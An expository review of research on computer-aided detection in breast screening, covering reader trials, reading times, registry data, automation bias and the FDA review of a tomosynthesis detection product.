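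Alberdi and colleagues also question whether readers should ignore missing prompts. They suggest that doing so may be psychologically impossible, and may also be wrong if a missing prompt carries information. It often does. If software marks 90% of cancers and places its false marks at random, an examination with no marks is about a tenth as likely as average to contain a cancer. But a reader who is unsure about a particular finding can't rely on this figure. In the British trial, the software tended to miss the same cancers that readers found difficult, so the absence of a prompt was least informative in the cases where readers most wanted help.

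Their proposed remedies include a simple procedure for giving missing prompts the right weight, and occasional dummy cases with wrong output to remind readers how the software fails. They also suggest redesigning the software to make it impractical to depart from the intended way of reading.

Some of these observations come from artificial conditions. A third of the cases in the British trial were cancers, and participants acted as if they were reading alone. In everyday screening, readers have earlier mammograms and medical records, and often discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003), in *‘Repairing’ the Machine*, argue that conventional clinical trials miss this social side of the work. Prompts could have less influence in practice because readers have other evidence, but their influence might grow if readers come to trust the software with longer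 experience.

### What reading times reveal

*Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) summarises two earlier studies of how much time CAD adds to a reading. Khoo and colleagues found that British readers took 25 seconds per film examination without CAD and 45 seconds with it. Tchou and colleagues found that reviewing the CAD output added 19% to the time for a digital examination. The extra time was about 20 seconds in both studies, but it was a smaller percentage in Tchou's because the radiologists spent much longer on the reading itself.

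Tchou's study measured how much time CAD adds when radiologists follow the second-reader rule. An observer timed the reading without CAD, then timed how long the radiologist needed to take the marks into account. The marks added twenty seconds per examination, or more than half an hour over a session of 100. Because the experiment set the order, the result does not show what the same radiologists did when nobody was timing them.

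Schwartz and colleagues used clinical records instead of an observer. They studied 1,832 digital mammograms that ten US radiologists had read between 2011 and 2014 during weekend sessions, which had few interruptions. They took the time between one signed report and the next as the reading time. They suspected that radiologists ignored marks when there were many, in which case additional marks would not have lengthened the reading.

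The records did not support this suspicion. Each additional mark lengthened the reading by 4.35%, after adjustment for the number of images, the radiologist's assessment and breast density. A typical radiologist who took 120 seconds to read an examination without marks would take about 125 seconds with one mark and 131 seconds with two, the median number. The increase varied between radiologists, but Schwartz and colleagues estimated that it would be between 1.7% and 7.0% per mark for 95% of them. Each additional image lengthened the reading about twice as much as an additional mark.

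The simplest explanation for the extra time is that radiologists spent it looking at the marks, although Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain of this. A breast with many benign specks or lumps would get more marks, and might take longer to read even without the software.

The small size of the increase also suggests that radiologists searched beyond the marked places. If they had examined only those places, their reading time should have depended mainly on the number of marks, but most of it was the same with or without marks. Radiologists spent some of that time opening the images and entering the report, but they probably also spent a good deal of it searching.

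These times don't show when the radiologist looked at the marks. A radiologist who read the whole examination first could take as long, and sign the report at the same time, as one who opened the marks immediately. To tell them apart, researchers would need a record of when the marks appeared on screen and what the radiologist had examined by then.

### Correct marks that readers ignored

A radiologist who follows the rule can still fail to benefit from CAD by rejecting a correct mark. To examine how often this happened in Gilbert's trial, CADET II, two experienced radiologists reviewed the cancers and recorded how subtle each one was, what form it took and whether a CAD mark lay inside it.

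AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* gives results for 201 cancers for which the team knew what the software had marked. The single reader with CAD recalled the women in 160 of these cases and missed 41. In 16 of the missed cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly and the reader had dismissed the mark. Gilbert put this at 12% of the cases with correct marks.

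The team found no clear reason why readers ignored some correct marks. Breast density, the size of the cancer and the number and size of the marks made no difference. Readers ignored correct marks on 6 of 117 masses, 5 of 48 microcalcifications and 4 of 7 distortions of the normal tissue, according to AuntMinnie. Seven distortions are too few to say much about, but distortions are often faint and have no clear edge, so readers may mistake a correct mark on one for a false alarm. Readers were also more likely to ignore marks on subtle cancers, for which they most needed CAD, rejecting 12 out of 31.

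British readers rejected about one in ten of CAD's correct marks on microcalcifications, more than one might expect if they had trusted it with these as much as the American radiologists seemed to. But radiologists who use the marks to decide where to look can still reject some of them, because they must decide whether the microcalcifications are benign.

Gilbert found it reassuring that readers using CAD also recalled women whose cancers the software had not marked, which showed that they were doing at least some independent search. A later analysis of the same trial, *Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection* (2010), found that the cancers detected only by double reading tended to be in women with denser breasts, where normal tissue can more easily hide a cancer.

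A reader study in Chicago also found that radiologists were too quick to reject correct marks. CAD raised their sensitivity from 58% to 64% and increased recalls by a similar proportion, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. Nishikawa, an associate professor of radiology who discussed the results, said radiologists could find considerably more cancers if they took the correct marks more seriously. But they don't know which marks are correct, and the software also made about 600 false marks in the study, most of which the radiologists were right to reject. Nishikawa wanted the software to show how likely each finding was to be cancer, much as the scores in some deep-learning products now do.

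### Results in routine American use

CAD spread quickly in the United States after Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, raised payments for it in 2002. Schwartz and colleagues cite surveys of 400 mammography sites, just over 90% of which used CAD for screening in 2007, 2011 and 2016. Researchers could therefore compare large numbers of routine readings with and without CAD.

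Two such comparisons used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded group of registries that links mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. One covered 429,345 mammograms, mostly on film, from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using ImageChecker during that time. The other covered 625,625 digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them read with CAD. It included a separate analysis of 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without.

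| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after adopting CAD, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All radiologists, digital mammograms, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 radiologists who read both ways, 2003–2009 | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

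At the seven facilities, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of women, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, at 4.15 per 1,000 examinations before CAD and 4.20 after. The gain in sensitivity could have been due to chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. In the later data, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD. They no longer recalled more women when they used it, perhaps because they had become better at dismissing false marks.

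In the later data, radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts that often appears as microcalcifications. They found 1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 without. The rate for invasive cancers was about the same, at 2.9 with CAD and 3.0 without. We would expect this pattern if radiologists relied on CAD for microcalcifications and often dismissed its marks for masses, but it could also arise simply because the software was better at finding microcalcifications. Schwartz and colleagues cite some evidence of a wider benefit, from another large study in which CAD was associated with finding invasive cancers at an earlier stage.

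The result for the 107 radiologists is the most worrying because it compares the same people with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was about six percentage points lower with CAD, which could happen if they searched less carefully or felt reassured when the software marked nothing. But the typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of examinations, so the readings without it were relatively few and may have come from different facilities or kinds of patients. The odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD, but this estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from less than a third as high to almost equal.

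Supporters of second-reader use can reasonably respond to all these figures by pointing out that the registries recorded whether a facility or radiologist had used CAD, but not when the marks appeared or whether a full search came first. If many radiologists worked like most of those Zheng and colleagues observed, the comparisons measured a mixture of reading modes, and second-reader use might have done better on its own. Hartswood warned in 1999 that researchers who record only whether a system improves performance are likely to blame a failure on the software and overlook the possibility that people are not using it as intended.

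For the reason given in the reply, the figures can't show whether second-reader use works. They are still relevant because they describe what happened to women screened with CAD in ordinary clinics, whether or not their radiologists read the images before viewing the prompts.

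## What prompts do to marked and unmarked cancers

The American registries recorded whether a radiologist had used CAD, but not which cancers the software had marked. A correct prompt can help a radiologist find a marked cancer, while a radiologist who relies on prompts may overlook or dismiss an unmarked one. If the two effects cancel out, sensitivity stays the same and CAD appears to do nothing. To measure each effect, researchers have asked people to read the same mammograms with and without prompts, then analysed marked and unmarked cancers separately.

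### Gains, losses and the break-even point

Let c be the share of cancers that the software marks in the right place. Let h be the share of cancers that readers recall without the software, and a the share they recall with it. Readers may do much better on marked cancers than on unmarked ones, so h and a each have two values: h_m and a_m for marked cancers, h_u and a_u for unmarked cancers. The change in overall sensitivity is then:

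c(a_m − h_m) − (1 − c)(h_u − a_u)

The first term is the gain on marked cancers and the second is the loss on unmarked ones, each weighted by how common those cancers are.

When CAD is used as a second reader, it causes no loss of unmarked cancers if radiologists' unaided search is as careful as it would be without the software and they never withdraw a recall because a mark is missing. CAD can then raise sensitivity but not lower it. In concurrent use, radiologists may miss some unmarked cancers they would have found without CAD, so the net effect on sensitivity depends on the size of both this loss and the gain in marked cancers.

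Suppose prompts raise sensitivity for marked cancers by 4 percentage points (an invented figure). If the software marks 90% of cancers, this adds 3.6 points to overall sensitivity, and sensitivity for the unmarked 10% would have to fall by 36 points to cancel the gain. If the software marks 70%, the overall gain is 2.8 points, and a fall of about 9 points for the unmarked 30% would cancel it.

| Share of cancers marked | Loss on unmarked cancers that cancels a 4-point gain on marked ones |
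|---|---|
| 70% | 9 points |
| 80% | 16 points |
| 90% | 36 points |
| 95% | 76 points |

Software that marks nearly every cancer therefore leaves a wide margin for error. But if readers would have found most of the marked cancers anyway, the gain will be much smaller than 4 points, and a similarly small loss would be enough to cancel it.

### The British trial

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes a trial for the Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which funds research for the National Health Service, and a smaller trial that followed. Fifty British readers took part in the first trial between January 2001 and July 2002, of whom 30 were radiologists, 15 were radiographers and 5 were breast clinicians. Each reader read film mammograms from 180 women twice, once with ImageChecker's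 prompts and once without. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, which a panel later judged to be visible on the films.

The prompts were on a paper printout, and readers were told to look at the films in the normal way first. The trial therefore tested second-reader use, to the extent that readers followed the instructions.

Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the results. Without CAD, the readers made 2,994 decisions about women with cancer and got 741 wrong. ImageChecker had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741. If readers had acted on every correct mark and kept all their other recalls, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. With CAD, it rose by half a point, which could easily have been due to chance.

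| | Share of cancers | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark | 75% | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| Cancers without a correct mark | 25% | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| All cancers | 100% | 75.3% | 75.8% |

Readers who could see the marks still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times, so they achieved only about a ninth of the possible gain.

Neither the rise for marked cancers nor the fall for unmarked ones was statistically significant on its own. To look for an influence that might not show in the averages, Alberdi and colleagues counted the cases in which a reader made different decisions about the same woman with and without CAD. For correctly marked cancers, the decision was right only with CAD 147 times and right only without it 113 times. For the other cancers, it was right only with CAD 73 times and right only without it 89 times. The difference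 between these two patterns was statistically significant, but the test treats every decision as independent, even though the same 50 readers and 60 cancers appear throughout.

The clearest effect was on women without cancer. Among those whose mammograms ImageChecker had not marked, readers wrongly recalled 15.5% when they read without CAD and 9.7% when they read with it. Readers seem to have found the absence of marks reassuring, which is useful when the woman does not have cancer.

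In their second experiment, Taylor and colleagues chose cases to favour CAD. All 44 cancers were ones that a film reader had missed, and the researchers preferred those that CAD had marked. Sensitivity among the 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, but this could have been due to chance. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the software made too many false marks and too often missed subtle cancers, and that prompts could not help readers decide what a finding was. They also thought readers might make better use of prompts with more practice.

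### Why readers and software miss the same cancers

The possible gain in the HTA trial was only 10.5 points because ImageChecker tended to miss the cancers that readers missed. Without prompts, readers missed 14% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 57% of the others. ImageChecker marked three-quarters of all the cancers. If its errors had been unrelated to the readers' errors, it would also have marked three-quarters of the cancers they missed, and readers could have gained 18.6 points.

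The errors probably coincide because readers and software work from the same image. Dense tissue that hides the edge of a mass from a radiologist also leaves little contrast for an algorithm to detect. Developers also have to train software on cancers that someone has identified, so it may learn less about the kinds people find hardest to recognise.

The benefit of a second look depends on how many of the reader's missed cancers the software marks, not on how many cancers it marks in total. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) report that ImageChecker marked 36 of the 40 cancers in the trial that screening had found, but only 9 of the 20 that screening had missed. That undermines the promise of a second look. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise high sensitivity on screen-detected cancers while the software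 missed more than half of the cancers readers needed it for.

Like a backup in an engineered system, CAD provides little protection if it fails in the same cases as the reader, even if both are usually reliable. Alberdi and colleagues therefore suggest tuning CAD to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, perhaps separately for each reader. This could help more than raising its average sensitivity, but how much is uncertain, because these cancers may show few features that an algorithm can detect.

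### An experiment with many unmarked cancers

The HTA trial included too few cancers with no ImageChecker marks to show how readers respond to them. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment with many more such cancers. The manufacturer supplied mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. ImageChecker had correctly marked the cancer in 10 of these 30 cases, marked only other places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

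Twenty readers from the HTA trial read these cases with prompts, not knowing that the software would miss far more cancers than before. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers could not tell whether the prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were too hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without prompts. This second group recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

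Six experienced readers from the second group then looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. Based on their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram and excluded them. For the remaining 24, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without.

| What ImageChecker had done | Number of cancers | Sensitivity of readers with CAD | Sensitivity of readers without CAD |
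|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Marked nothing | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The difference was greatest, at 21 points, when ImageChecker had marked nothing. These readers had also been told to look at the films before the prompts. Prompts should not have lowered their sensitivity if they had all done so thoroughly and kept to their first decisions, so the instruction evidently did not ensure that they did both.

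This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because the researchers set up the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without, although Alberdi and colleagues considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. The table also suggests that the groups differed. Readers with CAD did 9 points worse even on correctly marked cancers, where prompts should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but they also wrongly recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

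If the 9 points reflect a general difference between the groups, the loss due to missing prompts would be about 12 points when ImageChecker had marked nothing and 3 points when it had marked only other places. This crude correction rests on very few cancers.

Only ten of the 20 readers with CAD completed a questionnaire afterwards, but their answers suggest that their trust in the software had carried over from the HTA trial. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although it had missed about a quarter then and two-thirds this time. Five thought the prompts had been more useful this time because fewer were distracting. Readers may be slow to notice when software they have learned to trust starts missing more cancers.

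### A loss that the second-reader rule would not prevent

Readers could lose sensitivity even while following the second-reader rule. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest that just knowing prompts will follow may change the first decision. A reader who is unsure about a faint finding might recall the woman if there were no software, but with it might provisionally decide against recall, expecting a prompt if the finding matters. However, the software is most likely to miss faint cancers, so it may not mark the finding.

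This reader searched the whole examination and withdrew no recalls, but still missed a cancer they would have recalled without CAD. Training readers not to withdraw recalls would not prevent this, and readers may not realise they are doing it.

The sequential reader studies that manufacturers ran for M-Vu and AccuDetect could not reveal a change in readers' first decisions, because the readers who gave the unaided result knew that the software's output would follow. If this made them less willing to recall doubtful findings, the unaided result would be too low and CAD would look better than it was. Gwise, the FDA statistician, worried about the opposite problem, an unusually careful first search. To measure either effect, researchers need a separate reading in which readers expect no software. The HTA trial included one, but nobody has shown how much of its small loss on unmarked cancers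 came from this change in the first decision.

### Looking at each finding separately

Most of these results count a recall as correct if the woman had cancer, even if the reader was worried about a different part of the breast. To check how often this happened, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (*CAD in mammography*, 2008) went back to the paper forms on which readers in the HTA trial had marked the location of each finding.

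The analysis covered 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. In 13.5% of the recalls for these women, the reader had not identified the cancer and recalled the woman for something else. This could still lead to a diagnosis, but the further tests would begin in the wrong place. There were 196 of these recalls with CAD and 196 without, so they do not explain why CAD seemed to have so little effect.

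An expert had identified 82 separate signs of cancer on these mammograms, 48 of which ImageChecker had marked correctly. With CAD, readers were 2.0 points more likely to judge these 48 signs suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to judge the other 34 suspicious. Since ImageChecker had marked 58.5% of the signs, the formula gives:

0.585 × 2.0 − 0.415 × 3.7 = −0.4 points

That is the average change the researchers measured, and it was too small to distinguish from zero. The gain and the loss that made up this average were both statistically significant, though the gain only barely. CAD had affected readers' judgements in both directions, which can't be seen from the average alone.

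Readers were also 4.7 points less likely to record the unmarked signs at all. They may have overlooked more of them, which would suggest a less thorough search. But a reader who noticed a sign and dismissed it might not have drawn it on the form either, so either kind of error could explain the drop.

False marks also affected readers, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely to judge a harmless area suspicious when they could see the software's mark on it. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that readers were using prompts to help judge whether a finding was cancer, which the manufacturer had told them not to do.

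When the group presented its results at a conference, a radiologist who regularly used breast CAD objected that making readers more suspicious of a marked finding was "exactly what CAD is for" (Barnes, 2008, *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*). The objection is reasonable because a mark is some evidence of cancer, but a radiologist who becomes more suspicious of marked findings will find it hard to stay as suspicious of unmarked ones.

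### Which readers gained and which lost

Povyakalo and colleagues examined whether CAD affected skilled and less skilled readers differently in the HTA trial. They measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, based on their reading without CAD. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

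The 44 less skilled readers gained 1.6 points with CAD on the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 hardest ones, with a plausible range from 3 to 26 points.

Skilled readers have more correct detections to lose on difficult cancers. Without CAD, the top six readers found 40% of the hardest cancers and the others found 29%, so most readers would have missed most of these cancers whatever the software did. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues describes a similar result from Galletta and colleagues' study of spelling and grammar checkers, in which errors the software failed to flag did more harm to skilled users than to less skilled ones.

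The estimate for the top six readers is uncertain because it comes from only about 90 decisions in each condition, and because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups after looking at the results. They also selected the top readers by their performance without CAD, so some of these readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time even if CAD had no effect. They did not think this had much influence, because a reader's skill score was not significantly related to their sensitivity.

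The 2008 analysis provides a better check, because it measured skill using the readings with and without CAD together. It also found that correct prompts helped less skilled readers, who made up more than two-thirds of the group, mainly with moderately difficult signs of cancer. The most skilled 10% to 20% were more likely to miss moderately difficult signs when CAD had marked them, even though the marks were correct. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract these readers, or that after many false marks they may have learned to treat a mark on a doubtful finding as a sign that it is harmless.

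If these differences are real, a trial's average result depends on which readers take part. A clinic with mostly less experienced readers might benefit from software that made no difference, or did harm, in a group of specialists. At the conference, another audience member suggested adjusting CAD to each reader's skill.

### Radiologists reading a sample from routine screening

An American study found a similar pattern with different readers and cases. Stephen Taplin and colleagues at Group Health, a Seattle health system, drew their cases from more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. According to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006), this was the first CAD study to use a random sample from a screened population instead of selecting visible cancers. Nineteen radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD,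 in sessions six months apart.

Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the results for cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram:

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cancers | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Unmarked cancers | 37.4% | 30.1% |
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |

With CAD, radiologists gained only 0.4 points on marked cancers and lost 7.3 points on unmarked ones. This difference was significant, and the pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year. With effects of this size, the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for the gains to offset the losses. The same radiologists read the same cases both times, so a difference between groups cannot explain this result, although it might explain the result of the 2004 experiment.

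Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software instead of trusting their own interpretation. He and his colleagues recommended training radiologists to recognise the masses, asymmetries and distortions that CAD tends to miss.

CAD also raised specificity from 72% to 75%, or about 30 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women, probably because of the same deference, since most findings without a mark are harmless. If the small fall in overall sensitivity is real, every 14,000 women screened in the United States would have about one more missed cancer and 400 fewer false recalls. Some radiologists might accept that trade-off. It would probably be less favourable in practice, because radiologists in American clinics have a specificity of about 90%, so they have fewer false recalls to avoid. The harm would also fall entirely on women with unmarked cancers, about one in 14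 of whom would lose a recall they would have had without CAD.

### Changing the marks on the same images

Unmarked cancers are usually harder to see, so a fair test of prompts compares readings in which only the marks differ. Zheng and colleagues ran such a test a few years before they observed radiologists using CAD in the clinic. According to Alberdi and colleagues, seven radiologists read digitised mammograms in one condition without prompts and four with them. In the prompted conditions, the researchers controlled how many abnormalities the prompts missed and how many false prompts appeared.

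Radiologists missed more abnormalities in unprompted areas when the prompts were less accurate. Zheng and colleagues concluded that accurate prompts could improve performance considerably, but poor ones could worsen it in both prompted and unprompted areas.

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) reports the settings and the results for one reader. The study used 120 mammograms with 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. The prompts marked 90% or 50% of these, with an average of 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. For comparison, the older CAD product that Mayo and colleagues tested made 0.92 false marks per image.

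This reader ignored every marked region and looked for abnormalities only elsewhere in the image. The reader found 76% of the abnormalities without prompts, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones with prompts, and did worse when there were more false prompts. Reliance on the software probably doesn't explain this, because the reader was deliberately searching for what the software had missed. The marks may have been distracting, or dealing with them may have interrupted the search. But this was only one reader, and the unmarked abnormalities may have been harder to find than average.

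Manufacturers can make software mark more cancers by lowering its threshold, but it will then also make more false marks. The lower threshold raises c in the formula, but the extra false marks may lead readers to miss a larger share of the cancers that remain unmarked.

The loss may result from a less thorough search. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes research by Drew and colleagues in which people using CAD spent less time searching outside the marked areas.

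Not every study found a loss. *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour* (Gilbert, McGee and colleagues, 2005), an evaluation in the British screening programme, found that readers were not adversely influenced when CAD left an abnormality unmarked. The size of the loss probably depends on the readers, the software and the setting. Cancers were far more common in most of the experiments than in real screening, which may change how readers respond to prompts.

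### Wrong output from newer software

Deep-learning products could change both terms of the formula. Many of them give scores, and a high score may lead a radiologist to recall a cancer they would otherwise have dismissed. Readers in the HTA trial missed 279 cancers even though prompts marked them, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But a low score reassures more explicitly than the absence of a prompt, and radiologists who have learned that the software is usually right may be more willing to accept that reassurance.

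Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how far radiologists would follow wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the findings are. The radiologists believed an AI system had made the suggestions. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

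Experience therefore gave some protection, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. These figures do not measure the loss in the formula, because they compare right advice with wrong advice, without a comparison to no advice. A suggested category for the whole examination is also likely to influence the radiologist more than a mark on one region, because choosing that category is the radiologist's task.

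The 2026 chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues came closer to testing unmarked abnormalities, but its mixed results came from only three radiologists and 12 unmarked nodules, too few to show how common a large loss would be.

Even when a product marks most cancers, its net benefit may be small for particular types. cmAssist, for example, found 80% of invasive lobular cancers, so a 16-point loss in radiologists' detection of the 20% it missed would cancel a 4-point gain on those it marked. Radiologists who had learned to trust the software on more common cancers might not know to search more carefully for this type.

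## How tomosynthesis brought concurrent display

The second-reader rule dates from when a mammogram was four flat images and reviewing the software's marks afterwards added only about 20 seconds. Tomosynthesis produces stacks of slices, which take much longer to read. Manufacturers began to sell detection software to shorten the reading, whereas earlier products had been a check on it. Software can save time only if the radiologist sees its output during the reading, so the new products did not require a complete unaided reading first.

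### How long a stack takes to read

Tomosynthesis largely separates the layers of tissue that overlap in a flat mammogram, but the radiologist has to scroll through them. With slices 1 mm apart, a breast compressed to 6 cm produces about 60 images per view, or 240 for the usual four views. Conant, Toledano and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence* that tomosynthesis takes almost twice as long to read as a flat mammogram.

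Other measurements suggest a larger difference in reading time. *A comparison of reading times in full-field digital mammography* reports stopwatch timings of four consultant radiologists. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* gives reading times for women in an Oslo screening trial whom every reader rated normal and who had no cancer two years later. Two reader studies also timed radiologists on both kinds of examination. One tested an AI-enhanced 2D image (*Comparisons between artificial intelligence computer-aided detection synthesized mammograms and digital mammograms*), and the other tested an AI-generated 2D image (*Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography*).

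| Setting | Flat mammogram | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Stopwatch timings (median) | 17 s | 66 s |
| Oslo trial, normal examinations (median) | 25 s | 62 s, including flat mammogram |
| Reader study of AI-enhanced image (mean) | 41 s | 99 s, including flat mammogram |
| Reader study of AI-generated image (mean) | 55 s | 123 s, including flat mammogram |

The Oslo figures are the most relevant to screening, where nearly every examination is normal. The extra 37 seconds per examination would add about an hour to a session of 100.

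Reviewing marks after the reading would add still more time. The radiologist would have to return to the right slice in the stack and scroll up and down around it, whereas on a flat image they only have to look at the marked place again. If this lengthened the reading by 19%, as Tchou and colleagues measured for flat digital mammograms, a normal Oslo examination would take about 74 seconds to read, nearly three times as long as a flat mammogram.

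A mark in a stack can also show how deep the suspicious region lies, so the software can take the radiologist straight to the slice where the region is clearest. This is much less useful after a complete reading, because the radiologist has already scrolled through that slice.

### PowerLook Tomo Detection

On 24 March 2017 the FDA approved iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection for concurrent use with examinations from a GE tomosynthesis machine. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017), no other concurrent detection software existed for flat mammograms or tomosynthesis.

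The software works with GE's synthetic 2D image, a flat picture that the machine computes from the slices. The process has four steps:

1. The software searches the slices for masses, distortions and asymmetries, and selects up to five suspicious regions in each stack.
2. It blends these regions into the synthetic image, removing the tissue that lies above and below them so that they stand out.
3. The radiologist looks at the enhanced image and can jump from a suspicious region to the slice that contains it.
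4. The radiologist confirms or dismisses the finding in the slices.

iCAD settled on five regions after showing prototypes to radiologists, who thought that more would be distracting.

The software enhances regions of the image without drawing symbols or outlines. An enhanced region is still a prompt, but the radiologist may not recognise it as one because, unlike a triangle drawn on the image, a blended mass just looks like a clearer mass. It may also be harder to tell which parts of the image the software did not enhance.

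The software also enhances regions in healthy breasts. iCAD tested it with one stack per breast, so a woman could have up to ten enhanced regions. At five cancers per 1,000 women, that could mean 2,000 false detections for every true one, compared with about 400 for older CAD. Few radiologists would want to go back over ten places after finishing a reading, but it is easier to tolerate them standing out during the reading, particularly if they help the radiologist move through the stack.

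The enhancement made many cancers easier to see. A radiologist who knew where the cancers were judged that a colleague could detect 27 of 52 soft-tissue cancers on the ordinary synthetic image and 47 on the enhanced one.

PowerLook does not detect calcifications. The same radiologist's figures imply that all 16 cancers that appeared only as calcifications were visible on the ordinary synthetic image, but only 15 on the enhanced one. A difference of one cancer is weak evidence, but iCAD did warn users that blended areas could obscure other areas. It also told them to review the complete set of images for calcifications and anything else the software had missed. Radiologists were therefore still supposed to search the whole examination, but no longer before seeing the software's output.

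### The pivotal study

iCAD's main study compared concurrent use with unaided reading. Twenty US radiologists each read 240 cases twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Sixty-one of the women had cancer. Another 77 had a finding that had led to a recall or biopsy but was not cancer, and the remaining 102 had normal examinations. The radiologists had no earlier images or medical histories.

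| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.841 | 0.850 |
| Sensitivity, all 61 cancers | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Sensitivity, 48 cancers with a soft-tissue finding | 83.7% | 87.1% |
| Sensitivity, 13 cancers with calcifications only | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 52.7% | 50.9% |

Reading time fell by 29.2%, or 19.6 seconds on average. This is about as much time as older CAD had added to reading a flat mammogram. (*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* originally reported the 29.2% as an increase; Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) published a correction.) The radiologists knew they were being timed and that the software was supposed to make them faster, so they may have hurried when they had it. Timing also stopped before they recorded their findings.

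The 13 cancers with only calcifications show how readers with concurrent output did on cancers that PowerLook could not have detected. The 20 radiologists made 260 readings of these cancers in each condition, so the fall from 88.1% to 87.3% amounts to only about two more misses.

This is reassuring, but the test was favourable because radiologists who know that software ignores calcifications have good reason to look for them themselves. They get no warning when it misses a mass. When PowerLook was tested alone on a set with the same numbers and types of cancer, it missed four of the 48 cancers with a soft-tissue finding. Radiologists' results on such cancers would show more about whether they still search independently, but four are too few for a useful estimate.

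### What non-inferiority means

iCAD had to show both that radiologists read faster with PowerLook and that their accuracy was not much worse. Software that improved accuracy without saving time would have failed.

The accuracy requirement was a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin set in advance. iCAD's margin was 0.05 in AUC. PowerLook would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in AUC lay above −0.05. The measured change was +0.009, with an interval from −0.012 to +0.030, so it passed comfortably.

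The margin of 0.05 was generous. An AUC of 0.841 means that radiologists comparing a random cancer case with a random cancer-free case rate the cancer as more suspicious about 84 times in 100. A loss of 0.05 would reduce this to 79. The margin was almost as large as the 0.057 improvement in AUC with the next version of the software.

The FDA concluded that radiologists could read more quickly "without a statistically significant decrease" in performance. That wording understates the result, because a small study can easily miss a large decrease. The confidence interval shows that any decrease in average AUC was probably no more than about 0.012.

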